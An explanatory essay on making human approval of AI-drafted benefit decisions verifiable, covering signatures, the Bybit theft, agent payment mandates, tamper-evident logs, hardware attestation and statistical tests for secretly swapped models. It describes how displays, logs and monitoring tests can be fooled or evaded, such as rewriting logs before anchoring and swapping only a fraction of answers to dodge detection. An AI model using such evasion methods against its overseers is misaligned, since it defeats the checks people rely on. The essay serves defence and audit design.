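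The approved letter m has the hash h = H(m), and the approver's signature is s = Sign(k, h), where k is her private key. When the claimant appeals a year later, an expert takes the stored letter m′, computes H(m′) and uses her public key to check it against s. The check fails if H(m′) differs from h.

A successful check shows that the officer's key signed exactly these bytes, assuming nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. It does not prove that she used the key herself, opened the letter or understood it.

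Article 26 of the eIDAS Regulation, the EU's 2014 law on electronic identification and signatures, sets a similar standard for "advanced" electronic signatures. The signature must be uniquely linked to the signer and capable of identifying her. She must create it with data, in practice a key, that she can, with a high level of confidence, use under her sole control. The signature must also be linked to the signed data so that any later change to the data is detectable.

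The last requirement is a usable legal definition of detectable change, but the word "subsequent" limits it to changes made after signing. If an officer's screen shows six weeks but the file already contains six months when she signs, nothing changes afterwards and the signature can still meet all four requirements. An agency whose server can apply an officer's key without her may not meet the requirement of sole control.

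### What you see is what you sign

Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen of the security company Cryptomathic coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) in 1998. Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* defines it as being able to demonstrate that the text on the signer's screen is authentic. Ordinary signing software often can't do this.

The approval screen may show a summary from a database, such as "Refuse, six weeks", that doesn't match the letter. It may also hide part of the letter, for instance in a collapsed section or in white text on a white background. Or the file may look different on different machines. Alsaid and Mitchell, in *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures*, point out that a document with dynamic content can change its appearance while its signature stays valid. Suppose the refusal letter contains a field that calculates the appeal deadline as thirty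 days from the date the letter is opened. The officer sees one deadline when she signs and a tribunal sees a later one, although no byte of the file has changed.

Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, argue that the phrase is wrong if people take it literally. A signer signs bits and never sees them. She sees what her software makes of them. They propose a requirement that covers later readers as well:

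F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

F_S stands for everything the signer's system does to turn the file into an image on the screen, F_V for what the verifier's system does, and ≡ for "has the same meaning as". The two images needn't be identical, just as a faxed order is still an order if the copy is blurry but complete and unambiguous. However, the requirement has to hold for every verifier, on any computer, at any time after signing. An agency can't test a letter on software that doesn't exist yet, so in practice it has to restrict what the file may contain.

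### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, through a transaction that Bybit's authorised signers had approved. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea but does not discuss what the signers saw. In October 2025, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), through which eleven states monitor sanctions on North Korea, published a fuller official account that lists the loss as $1.46 billion.

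The MSMT found that the signers saw a routine internal transfer on their screens while they were actually approving a request to hand over control of the wallet that held the money. The report cites two private companies, NCC Group and Fireblocks, for this finding, so it does not independently confirm their work. Bybit also said that the thieves had deceived its signers, and that outside investigators had found no sign of a break-in at the exchange itself. The false display came from software that another company supplied.

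The wallet required approval from several people, and all of them gave it, but extra signers add little protection when everyone relies on the same false screen. A theft of about $230 million from the Indian exchange WazirX in July 2024 may have exploited the same weakness. The transaction needed four signatures, three from WazirX and one from an outside custodian. An investigation found no evidence that anyone had compromised the three devices WazirX used. Security researchers suspect that the signers approved something other than the transfer they expected, but the MSMT presents this as speculation.

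Checking Bybit's signatures afterwards would not have revealed the tampering, because the right people had signed the transaction that took place. A benefits agency that relied on signatures alone would also be unable to detect this kind of tampering.

### Making the screen match the file

Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, consider signing on a general-purpose computer untrustworthy in principle because it is extremely difficult to confirm that nobody has tampered with the machine. One remedy is to display the text on a second device that the drafting tool does not control. This works best if that device also holds the signing key and signs only the file it displays.

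Banks have tried this on a small scale. In *Designed to Fail*, Blom, de Koning Gans and colleagues (2012) studied a card reader from a large Dutch bank, with its own screen and keypad, that customers connected to their computers to authorise payments. They thought such a set-up could be a very strong defence against an attacker who controls the customer's browser, but the paper's title suggests that this one failed.

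A payment fits on a tiny screen because it consists of an amount and an account number. A two-page letter does not, so the agency would have to buy every officer something closer to a second computer, which is harder to secure than a card reader. The officer would also have to read the letter there. Bybit's signers had a separate hardware device, but they approved the transaction without verifying its full details on it, says Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, which helped investigate the theft, in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*.

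The officer would have less to read if they signed only a short list of fields (outcome, period, ground, appeal deadline) and a fixed template turned the list into a letter. If nobody signs the template, someone can change the wording around the fields without changing the fields, so that "six weeks" becomes the minimum period instead of the full period. Scheibelhofer's *What You See Is What You Sign* describes a way to display such structured documents reliably on different computers. It includes signed stylesheets, the rules that turn the data into a readable page.

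This approach limits what an officer can express. Josang and Alfayyadh's method works directly only on plain text in the basic ASCII character set, which has no accented letters, so it could not print the name José correctly. Fields also handle reasons badly. An officer can choose "left without good cause" from a menu, but she needs sentences to explain why a doctor's note written nine days later did not persuade her. When a tool drafts those sentences, it can add a finding she never made.

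An agency can also make approval lapse whenever the text changes. Before a letter goes out, the mailing system computes its hash and compares it with the hash the officer signed. If the two differ, the letter goes back to her. This check is easy to build, and it catches a tool that regenerates the letter after her last edit. But correcting a postcode also cancels the approval, and officers who have to approve the same letter three times will probably read it less carefully by the third. Managers may then exempt "minor" edits, but changing "weeks" to "months" alters only a few characters and could pass as minor. The check also has to run outside the drafting system, because anyone who could alter the letter there could also switch off the check. It would not have helped Bybit, where the request was already false when the signers approved it.

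### Confirmation codes and random challenges

Internet voting has a harder version of the same problem, because the voter's computer encrypts her vote into a form she cannot read. *MERGE* (Adida, Caron and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for military voters overseas, reviews several ways to check the computer.

The Norwegian and Swiss systems use confirmation codes. The voter receives a printed sheet in the post with a code for each option. After she votes, the system sends back a code, and she checks that it matches the one on her sheet for the option she chose. A computer that secretly changed her vote would not have the right code to display.

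At the benefits office, a separate server could read the final letter and return a code for the period it contains. If the officer's printed sheet lists 4821 for six weeks and 7730 for six months, she can tell which period was in the letter the server received. Each letter would need fresh codes, since a compromised screen could otherwise record the codes from earlier letters and display the expected one after a later letter had been altered. Printing and delivering the sheets securely is expensive. The method also fails if anyone leaks the codes, and Adida and colleagues point out that voters can't verify that their codes have stayed secret. It can't protect the reasons in the letter either, because it covers only choices that fit on a sheet.

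A different technique, named after the cryptographer Josh Benaloh, lets the voter test the machine at random. The machine encrypts her vote and commits to the result by giving her the encrypted vote or a hash of it. She chooses whether to cast the vote or challenge it only after receiving this. If she challenges it, the machine has to reveal the random numbers it used in the encryption. A separate device repeats the calculation and checks that the encrypted vote contains her choice. In the usual version, she then discards that vote, which is no longer secret, and starts again. This order protects voters because a machine that alters votes has to commit to each one before anyone knows whether the voter will challenge it.

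The agency could use a simpler version, since the letter is not secret from the officer. The system would print the hash of the final letter, and the officer would then roll dice to decide whether to check it. To check it, she would use a separate device to fetch the file, confirm that its hash matches the printout and display the text beside her own note. She could still approve the letter afterwards. Estonia's internet voting system similarly lets voters check the vote they actually cast. Someone outside the drafting system would also have to confirm that the stored record has the printed hash for every letter, whether or not the officer checked it. Otherwise the system could print the hash of a correct letter and store a different one.

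If the officer checks each letter with probability c, and a check always exposes an alteration, then the probability that k altered letters all go undetected is (1 − c)^k. With one letter in ten checked, a single altered letter has a 90% chance of going undetected, so any one claimant gets little protection. The chance that fifty altered letters all go undetected is only about 0.5%, or about 2% if officers spot the difference in three checks out of four. An office that sends 200 letters a day would make about twenty checks, which at a minute each is far less work than checking every letter on a second screen.

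Adida and colleagues concede that ordinary voters may neglect the procedure or get it wrong because it is complex. *An Internet Voting System Fatally Flawed in Creative New Ways* (Appel and Stark, 2024) criticises the MERGE proposal, but its objections apply to most such checks. A hacked machine can display false instructions for verifying votes. The checking device is also a computer that needs protection, and if one company supplies both, a criminal who breaks into one may be able to break into the other. An altered approval screen could likewise display a message that no check is needed that day. The officer therefore has to learn the procedure from a person or a printed card, and the second device should come from a different supplier.

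### Signed mandates for AI agents

Payment companies have begun to build some of these remedies into purchases by AI agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced in September 2025, relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what a user has authorised.

In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shop signs the contents and price of the basket before the user approves a particular purchase. The AI agent then prepares a mandate containing the hash of that signed basket. A "trusted surface", a screen that the parties trust to obtain informed consent, shows the user the purchase and gets her signature. The shop rejects the purchase if the hash in the mandate does not match the basket it issued. A second mandate, for the payment, contains the same hash, so nobody can use approval for one basket to pay for another.

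The specification treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so it bars language models from the trusted surface and requires deterministic code there. A benefits agency could adopt the same rule. The drafting tool would write the letter but have no part in displaying it for approval, and the approval screen would not include an AI summary.

AP2 also lets an agent buy things while the user is away. The user signs limits in advance, such as running shoes for under $100, and the agent signs the final purchase with its own key. The shop checks that the purchase falls within the limits. The specification recommends that the advance approval expire as soon as the task allows, and the agent may not present it again unless the first attempt was rejected. These limits are sensible for spending, but an officer who approved letters this way would be approving a policy, so no person would have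 decided the warehouse worker's claim.

The AP2 specification states that mandates which pass its checks can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw", but the signatures prove only what the user's key signed. Whether the user saw the same text depends on the trusted surface, just as Bybit's signers depended on a screen they trusted. One company may fill every role, including the agent and the trusted surface. A shop may also accept a signature from an approved agent provider in place of the user's own credential. The specification leaves others to decide how long to keep the evidence and how to use it in a dispute.

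Mastercard developed a related framework, Verifiable Intent, with Google. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised, and says the company will build it into its Agent Pay service within months. According to Shopifreaks' *Google and Mastercard contribute agentic commerce standards to FIDO Alliance* (2026), Mastercard announced the framework in March 2026. By the end of April, both companies had contributed their work to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for signing in without passwords. The alliance's payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, was using the two schemes as the basis for common specifications, so neither was yet a finished industry standard.

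### Linking the approval to the action

A correct letter can still lead to the wrong action. The officer signs a six-week refusal and the man's letter says six weeks, but the payment system stops his money for six months. The signature on the letter is still valid.

Brömme proposes keeping evidence of the approval and what followed it. In his example, one AI agent finds a fault in a company's cloud settings, another recommends a repair, a human analyst approves it and a third agent carries it out. The system would record hashes of the original finding, the handover between agents, the recommendation with the policy that applied, the approval, the exact instruction the third agent executed and the resulting state of the settings. An investigator could then use these unaltered records to compare the approved action with the executed one.

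Comparing hashes can't show whether a letter and a payment instruction agree, because they are different files and their hashes differ even when both specify six weeks. A program has to read the period from each and compare the two values, which is another reason to have the officer sign structured fields alongside the prose. To save money and protect privacy, Brömme would record high-impact events individually and group routine ones. Stopping someone's income is surely a high-impact event.

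Brömme reports no tests of the design, and he acknowledges that a compromised system could hide the real event and record a harmless substitute. He suggests signing each event at its source, keeping keys in hardware and dividing duties between separate components. At the benefits office, the payment system would sign a record of what it did, and the software that displays the letter would be unable to write either that record or the record of the officer's approval.

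## How can later changes to the record be detected?

A digital signature exposes any change to the letter it covers, but it doesn't help if someone removes the letter and the signature together. An administrator could delete the warehouse worker's refusal from the archive. If he also had access to the officer's key, he could sign a new letter for six months and put last year's date on it. To detect this, the agency needs evidence of which letters existed on which day, in a form its own staff can't secretly change.

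### Three linked records

A tamper-evident log is a list of records in which each record contains the hash of the one before it. Suppose the benefits office approves three decisions in one morning. The log stores the first three columns of this table, and anyone who checks the log computes the last column. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters, though real ones often have 64.

| Record | Decision | Hash of the previous record | Hash of this record |
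|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim 101: award | none | 3f9a |
| 2 | Claim 102: refuse, six weeks | 3f9a | b71c |
| 3 | Claim 103: refuse, four weeks | b71c | 52e0 |

Someone then changes record 2 to "six months". A checker who recomputes its hash gets 9d44, but record 3 still contains b71c, so the check fails. Deleting record 2 also makes the check fail, because record 3 would then follow record 1, whose hash is 3f9a, not b71c.

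The owner of the log can repair the broken link by writing 9d44 into record 3. This changes the hash of record 3 to e8b3, and every link matches again. Rewriting a longer log is also quick. The prototype in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) took about 48 millionths of a second to log a record on an Apple computer. At that speed, rewriting 10,000 records would take about half a second.

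An external anchor, a copy of the log's latest hash held by someone who does not run the log, makes this rewriting detectable. If an ombudsman received the hash 52e0 at noon, the rewritten log no longer leads to that value, and the owner can't change the ombudsman's copy. The ombudsman never sees the letters, and a year of daily hashes takes up about 12 kilobytes. If he keeps them all, the first day whose hash no longer matches is the day of the earliest altered record. The owner can still rewrite anything logged since the last anchor without detection, so an agency that anchors every hour leaves at most an hour's letters exposed.

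### Finding one letter among a million

Suppose the warehouse worker's letter is the first of a million records in the log. To prove with a simple chain that his letter leads to the anchored hash, the agency would have to supply data for each of the 999,999 later records.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proof much shorter. A program hashes each letter, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until a single hash, called the root, is left. With four letters, the root is

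H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) ).

The agency anchors the root. To prove that letter 3 is in the log, it hands over h₄ and the combined hash of letters 1 and 2, which together are called an inclusion proof. The worker's lawyer hashes his client's letter to get h₃, combines it with h₄, combines the result with the other hash, and compares the answer with the ombudsman's copy of the root.

Doubling the number of letters adds only one hash to the proof. A million letters need about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) built a log of 80 million events and could prove the presence of any one of them in about 3 kilobytes, whereas a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

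The proof is small enough to fit in a barcode, so the agency could print it on each letter's cover sheet if it computed the root before posting the letters. The claimant could then check his letter against the anchor years later without asking the agency for anything.

### From laboratory notebooks to public logs

Researchers first linked records in this way to prove the dates of documents. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, took as their model the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. They imagined a company that stamps the hashes of clients' documents with the time. To stop the company from colluding with a client, they included details of the preceding request in each certificate. The company then can't backdate a document, because other clients already hold the certificates that should have mentioned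 it. The one fraud still possible was to prepare a whole false chain, long enough to wear out the most suspicious challenger.

"How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document" also proposes a scheme without a central company. The document's hash seeds a pseudorandom generator that picks k clients as witnesses, and each of them signs the hash with the time. If a fraction ε of the clients would sign a false time, a forger has to try about ε⁻ᵏ hashes before one selects only dishonest witnesses. With one client in ten dishonest and ten witnesses, that is about ten billion attempts.

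*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) introduced hash trees and suggested printing each day's root in a newspaper, since libraries in many places would keep the newspaper on microfilm. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show Haber with Surety's hash printed in the New York Times.

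Bayer and colleagues also explained how a time-stamp can preserve an old signature's value as evidence. If the officer's key leaks in 2028, anyone who obtains it can sign letters in her name, and her genuine letters come under suspicion too. A letter that the agency logged with its signature in 2026 remains good evidence, because the log shows that the signature existed before the leak.

In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, considered a machine that works correctly until someone breaks into it. The machine uses a secret key to compute a check value for each record, then replaces the key with its hash (Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)) and erases the old one. An intruder who steals the current key can't work out earlier keys, and so can't forge earlier records. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the starting key and can check the whole log. Schneier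 and Kelsey noted that this method can detect deletion but not prevent it, which would take something like a write-once disc or a paper printout.

Crosby and Wallach assumed that the log's owner might be dishonest from the start. In their design, outsiders can demand proof that a particular record is in the log, and proof that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. Somebody has to make these demands, because an owner who knows nobody will check can alter the records freely. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites to browsers. It uses the kind of tree data structure that Crosby and Wallach described, according to *Auditable logs?*, Nordberg's 2014 post to a cryptography mailing list.

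### Gaps in a valid log

Checking the hashes in a log can't detect a decision that was never logged. If a clerk writes a refusal in a word processor and posts it himself, every hash will still match. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that their system can't detect such omissions. The remedy is to compare the log with a list from another source. For example, the payment system has a list of everyone whose benefit stopped, and each of those people should have an approval in the log. Brömme suggests a monitoring program for such comparisons, but it works only if an independent source defines the events to expect. The mailing system could also reject any letter without a log entry, but this wouldn't stop a clerk who posts the letter himself.

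Someone can also cut off the end of a log. If it holds 200 records and an intruder deletes the last 40, the remaining 160 still link correctly. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine writes a closing record and then destroys its key. An intruder can't forge a closing record at an earlier point, since the key for that point no longer exists. For a log that never closes, the anchor can include the number of records. An ombudsman who noted 200 records at noon will notice if only 160 remain. He also has to check that the agency keeps sending him hashes, because an agency that delays its anchors has more time to make changes.

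An agency could also keep two versions of its log, one with six weeks for the tribunal and one with six months for the auditor. Each version is valid by itself, so neither reader can find a fault alone. They have to compare the latest hashes they received, or get them from one public place such as a newspaper. Some logs use witnesses, outside organisations that sign the latest hash. This prevents conflicting versions only if each witness first checks that the new log extends the one it signed before.

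Suppose there are n witnesses and a hash counts only if k of them have signed it. For two conflicting hashes to count, at least 2k − n witnesses would have to sign both. With five witnesses, an agency would have to corrupt three of them if four signatures were required, but only one if three were required.

A reader may also get an incomplete answer from an intact log. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, notes that a log operator could return ten valid entries when twenty match the request, and each of the ten would pass every check. This could easily happen to a claimant who asks for all records on his case. Figuera lists three remedies: the operator signs a statement that the answer is complete, the reader downloads the entire log and searches it, or each record goes to several independent logs. Crosby and Wallach's trees offer a fourth remedy. Each branch carries a summary of the labels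 below it, so the operator can prove that the branches it left out contain nothing relevant.

No hashing scheme can detect an entry that was false when the system logged it. That includes anything a machine records after an intruder takes over, because, as Schneier and Kelsey observe, the intruder then controls what it writes. The agency can expose such an entry only with evidence from outside the system, such as the officer's own note or the other party's record of the transaction.

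### Receipts from the other side

Figuera objects that AI agents, or the companies that run them, usually write the logs of what the agents did. In his system, Sello, the service that receives an agent's request writes the record instead. The service signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The receipt contains the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and the reply.

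If the benefits office's payment system issued such receipts, editing the drafting tool's own log would not hide an instruction to stop payments for six months. The agency would still have to keep the instruction itself, because the receipt holds only its hash. If one administrator controls both the payment system and the drafting tool, the receipt is not independent evidence. Figuera accepts that a service can issue false receipts if it colludes with the agent's operator.

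In tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each receipt was 467 bytes before the log added its proof. The times don't include reaching a real log over a network, because Figuera used a simulated one. He puts adoption in 2026 at zero, because services have no reason to issue receipts unless a law or a payment scheme requires them.

An agent that avoids the participating services leaves no receipts. Figuera tentatively suggests having certain services send a signed message every few seconds, so that missing messages would be a warning. He has not built this, and notes that the agent's operator could block the messages.

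### When a record is safely stored

A record can also be lost by accident. Software often holds new data in temporary memory and writes it to disk a little later. If the power fails in between, the record may be lost even though an officer has already seen "approved" on her screen.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much closing this interval slows a system. His prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, logs the decisions of a program that checks requests to an AI system against a fixed policy, and returns a signed receipt stating whether the record has reached permanent storage. When it did not wait for storage, the prototype handled 27,193 requests a second, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited each time, it handled about 242 a second, with a delay of 16 milliseconds.

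A delay of 16 milliseconds would matter to a company that screens thousands of AI requests a second, but an office that approves 200 letters a day would not notice it. The office therefore has no good reason to show "approved" before the record is safe.

A person who keeps the receipt can later challenge the operator to produce the matching record. But Beshane's prototype runs on a single machine, and it can't detect when an operator restores the whole log to an older valid state or keeps two histories. Detecting either requires a witness outside the system. He also writes that the software released with an earlier version of his paper did not reproduce the performance the paper claimed. Beshane, Figuera, and Bindschaedler's group each measured their own design, and none of the three has tested one in an agency's daily work.

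### Does a blockchain add anything?

Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor their log on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep and no single organisation is supposed to control. Their system groups an AI agent's actions into batches of 100, builds a Merkle tree for each batch, and publishes one hash that also covers earlier batches.

The researchers attacked a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and switched on the protections one at a time. The table gives the number of attacks detected out of ten.

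| Type of attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With an anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete a record | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Swap the order | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Create a second version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The hash chain did not detect the edit and the deletion at the end of the log, because no later record contains the last record's hash. Only the anchor exposed a second version of the log. The chain detected other changes partly because the simulated attacker did not recompute the later hashes. A log owner who recomputed them would have passed every check until someone consulted the anchor.

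The events in these tests were artificial, except for 38 actions by real coding agents that the researchers used to check the speed. They estimated the cost by measuring the computing work for 100 transactions on a test network and multiplying it by assumed fees. On a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $2.30, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. An office with 200 letters a day would publish two hashes a day, which would cost less than two dollars a year on the cheaper network.

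The results show that an anchor is useful, but not that it should be a blockchain, because the researchers did not test a newspaper, a time-stamping service or a group of witnesses for comparison. They argue for a blockchain because it does not require the parties to a dispute to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. If the parties have agreed on an auditor, the researchers write, a public log or a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler. Brömme also acknowledges that other anchors could serve the same purpose.

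A claimant and a benefits agency usually have a tribunal or an ombudsman in common, and a few such witnesses would give them nearly everything a blockchain could. The case for a blockchain is stronger when two companies in different countries blame each other's AI agents and neither accepts the other's auditor. Even then, they have to know which blockchain account belongs to which company, and someone has to keep the full records, since the blockchain contains only their hashes.

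### Deleting personal data from a permanent log

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, while other laws require organisations to keep certain logs. If the chain contains the letters themselves, erasing one breaks the chain, just as tampering does.

The usual way to let an agency delete letters without changing the log is to store the letters elsewhere and put only their hashes in the log. But Beshane warns that hashes do not conceal fields with few possible values. If a record consists of a known claim number, one of ten outcomes and one of 52 periods, anyone can hash all 520 combinations in well under a second and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this. If the agency deletes the random number along with the letter, nobody can test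 guesses against the remaining hash.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each record with its own key and erase a record by making its key unrecoverable, which also makes encrypted copies in old backups useless. But the software derives each record's key from a key for the whole batch, so it can recreate a deleted key. To permanently erase one letter from a batch of 100, the agency has to get rid of the batch key and find a new way to protect the other 99 letters. The batch key comes from a master secret, so anyone who keeps that secret could recreate the batch key too. The researchers say that whether this kind of erasure satisfies the GDPR depends on the country, the rules on retention, and whether the remaining details can still be linked to a person.

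Crosby and Wallach's trees allow "safe deletion", in which the owner can prove that it removed only records it was allowed to remove. For example, the agency could label each letter with the date after which it may delete it, and each branch of the tree with the latest date below it. When the agency removes an expired branch, it leaves the branch's hash and date behind, so an auditor can confirm that the date has passed and that the root still matches. If someone had removed a letter due to stay until 2030, the auditor could tell from the branch's date that it was removed too early. The agency has to choose the labels before the log begins, so this method suits scheduled deletion better than deletion at one person's request.

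Someone who has altered a letter could also cover up the tampering by destroying the letter and its key and calling this a routine deletion. The agency should therefore log every deletion with the name of the person who authorised it, require a second person to agree, and wait until the time for an appeal has passed before deleting anything. Once the letter is gone, its hash proves only that some record existed on that day. A tribunal could use the hash to decide between six weeks and six months only if the claimant had kept his own copy of the letter, with its random number.

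## How can a user tell that the drafting tool itself has changed?

A log with an external anchor can prove that nobody has altered the warehouse worker's letter since March, but it can't show whether the tool that drafted the letter was the one the agency tested in January. A drafting tool has several parts, and any of them could change without the officer noticing.

| Part | What it does | A change the officer might miss |
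|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers a model learned in training, which determine its answers | A smaller, cheaper model replaces the tested one |
| Standing instructions | Text that the tool sends to the model with every case | A new line tells the model to stress the grounds for refusal |
| Reference documents | Laws and guidance that the tool looks up | Last year's rules on good cause replace the current ones |
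| Templates | Fixed wording around the draft | The appeal deadline drops from thirty days to twenty |
| Interface | Displays the draft and the file | The doctor's note moves to a collapsed panel |
| Serving software | Runs the model and sets how random its answers are | A bug sends some cases to the wrong machine |

Many changes to a drafting tool are ordinary updates. In January 2026, Together AI, a company that runs other developers' models, noted in its public changelog that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. Customers who read the changelog could test the new model. A change can also be a substitution, in which the vendor charges for one model and secretly runs another, usually to save money, or sabotage, in which an outsider or the vendor's own staff tampers with the tool.

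Accidental changes can look the same as tampering to a user. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot on X. It also describes bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. An agency can't tell the cause of a change from the drafts, but its contract can require notice of every update, so that any change without notice is a reason to investigate.

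### Checking files that the agency holds

An agency that runs the tool on its own computers can check the files directly. It first pins the version, naming one exact release instead of accepting whatever is newest. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, and the agency checks that its own copy has the same hash before loading it.

If the hash is on the same website as the model, an intruder could replace both. A digital signature from the developer is better protection, but it only shows where the model came from. A developer can sign a model that is faulty or that an employee has sabotaged.

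The agency should also hash the standing instructions, reference documents, templates and software, and list all the hashes in one signed file. Otherwise, a technician could add a sentence to the instructions and the weights would still pass every check. If the agency stores the hash of that file with each letter, it can later establish which version of the tool drafted the warehouse worker's refusal.

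People write software as readable source code, which a computer then converts into a program that is hard to inspect. Someone could add malicious code during the conversion. With a reproducible build, anyone who repeats the conversion from the same source gets the same bytes, so outsiders can build the program themselves and compare hashes. This works much less well for model weights, because few outsiders could afford to retrain a large model, and small differences in how the hardware calculates would probably produce different weights.

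### Attestation for a remote service

Many drafting tools run on the vendor's computers, where the agency can't hash anything. Pinning a version there amounts to trusting the vendor's promise. Attestation offers stronger evidence: it is a signed statement, made by hardware, of which software is running on a machine. It relies on a protected area of the processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A typical exchange works like this:

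1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the protected area starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads. The vendor has to set up the system so that this also covers the model weights.
3. The agency's computer sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the hash, the random number and a public key for the connection.
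5. The agency checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hash against the version it tested.
6. If both are right, the agency sends the case file, encrypted so that only the protected area can read it.

The random number stops the vendor from reusing an old statement. Signing the connection's key stops the vendor from getting a statement from one machine and using another to write the letter.

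*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this protection slows a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip. With 64 requests at a time, the chip produced 943 tokens (words or parts of words) a second instead of 971, a loss of less than 3%. With a single request, the loss was about 15%. Speed is therefore a smaller obstacle than getting vendors to offer attestation and getting someone to publish trustworthy hashes of the software and the model for customers to compare.

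With attestation, the agency has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the vendor. Attestation doesn't cover instructions or reference documents that the tool loads later, unless the attested software checks them too. It also doesn't cover the screen in the officer's office.

In 2025, security researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat some of these protections by attaching inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory. In some attacks they extracted the keys used for attestation, which would let a machine produce a valid attestation for software it wasn't running. The vendor or its data centre has that access, so attestation protects an agency better against a remote hacker than against a dishonest host.

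A mathematical proof that the right model produced an answer would not depend on the hardware. However, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to produce such a proof for a single prediction by a small image-recognition model.

### Do two sets of answers come from the same model?

Without attestation, the agency has to judge the tool by its answers. It could keep 100 old claims as test cases and run them every week, but a change in wording alone wouldn't show that the tool had changed. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services with randomness turned off, and the answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models.

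Comparing test scores is a less strict check. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a large Llama 3 model scored 78.2% and a smaller one 62.8%, so a swap between them would be obvious. But a compressed copy of the large model, which stores its weights with fewer digits to save memory, scored 77.8%, so that swap would be hard to detect. A vendor that recognised the test questions could also send only those to the genuine model. The agency should therefore keep adding new test cases and mix them in with real work.

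Gao and colleagues proposed a two-sample test, which needs no answer key. The tester gives the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service, several times each, and counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. "Refuse for six weeks" and "refuse for four weeks" match in three positions out of four, if each word is one token. With k for this count and E for an average, the difference between the two sources is

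D = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)].

Here p and p′ are answers to the same prompt from the trusted copy, and q and q′ are answers from the service. If both run the same model, answers from different sources match as often as answers from one source, and D is close to zero. To check whether a larger D could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups, compute D again, and repeat this many times. If the tester flags a service only when its D exceeds 95% of the shuffled values, the false alarm rate is limited to about 5%.

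Using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden pattern in the text that shows where it came from.) Running the test twice on independent samples would cut the chance of missing a typical alteration from 23% to about 5%, but would nearly double the false alarms.

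In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services, run by nine companies, that offered Llama models. The test flagged 11 services as different from the original models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version of a small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did. A badly configured service would also differ, so the results don't prove that anyone cheated. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose services all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that none of the companies saw the results before publication.

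Unofficial resellers appear to be worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined services that resell access to well-known models without disclosing where they get it. The researchers tested 24 models across three of these services, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The identity checks are probabilistic and can't establish what the sellers intended. A benefits agency is unlikely to buy from such a seller itself, but it should ask whether its vendor does.

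### When the vendor swaps only some answers

A dishonest vendor could avoid detection by using the cheaper model for only a fraction of requests. Cai and colleagues tried this against the two-sample test. When a compressed copy of a large model produced 20% of the answers, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. For smaller models, the test detected the compressed copy less than 20% of the time even when that copy generated every answer.

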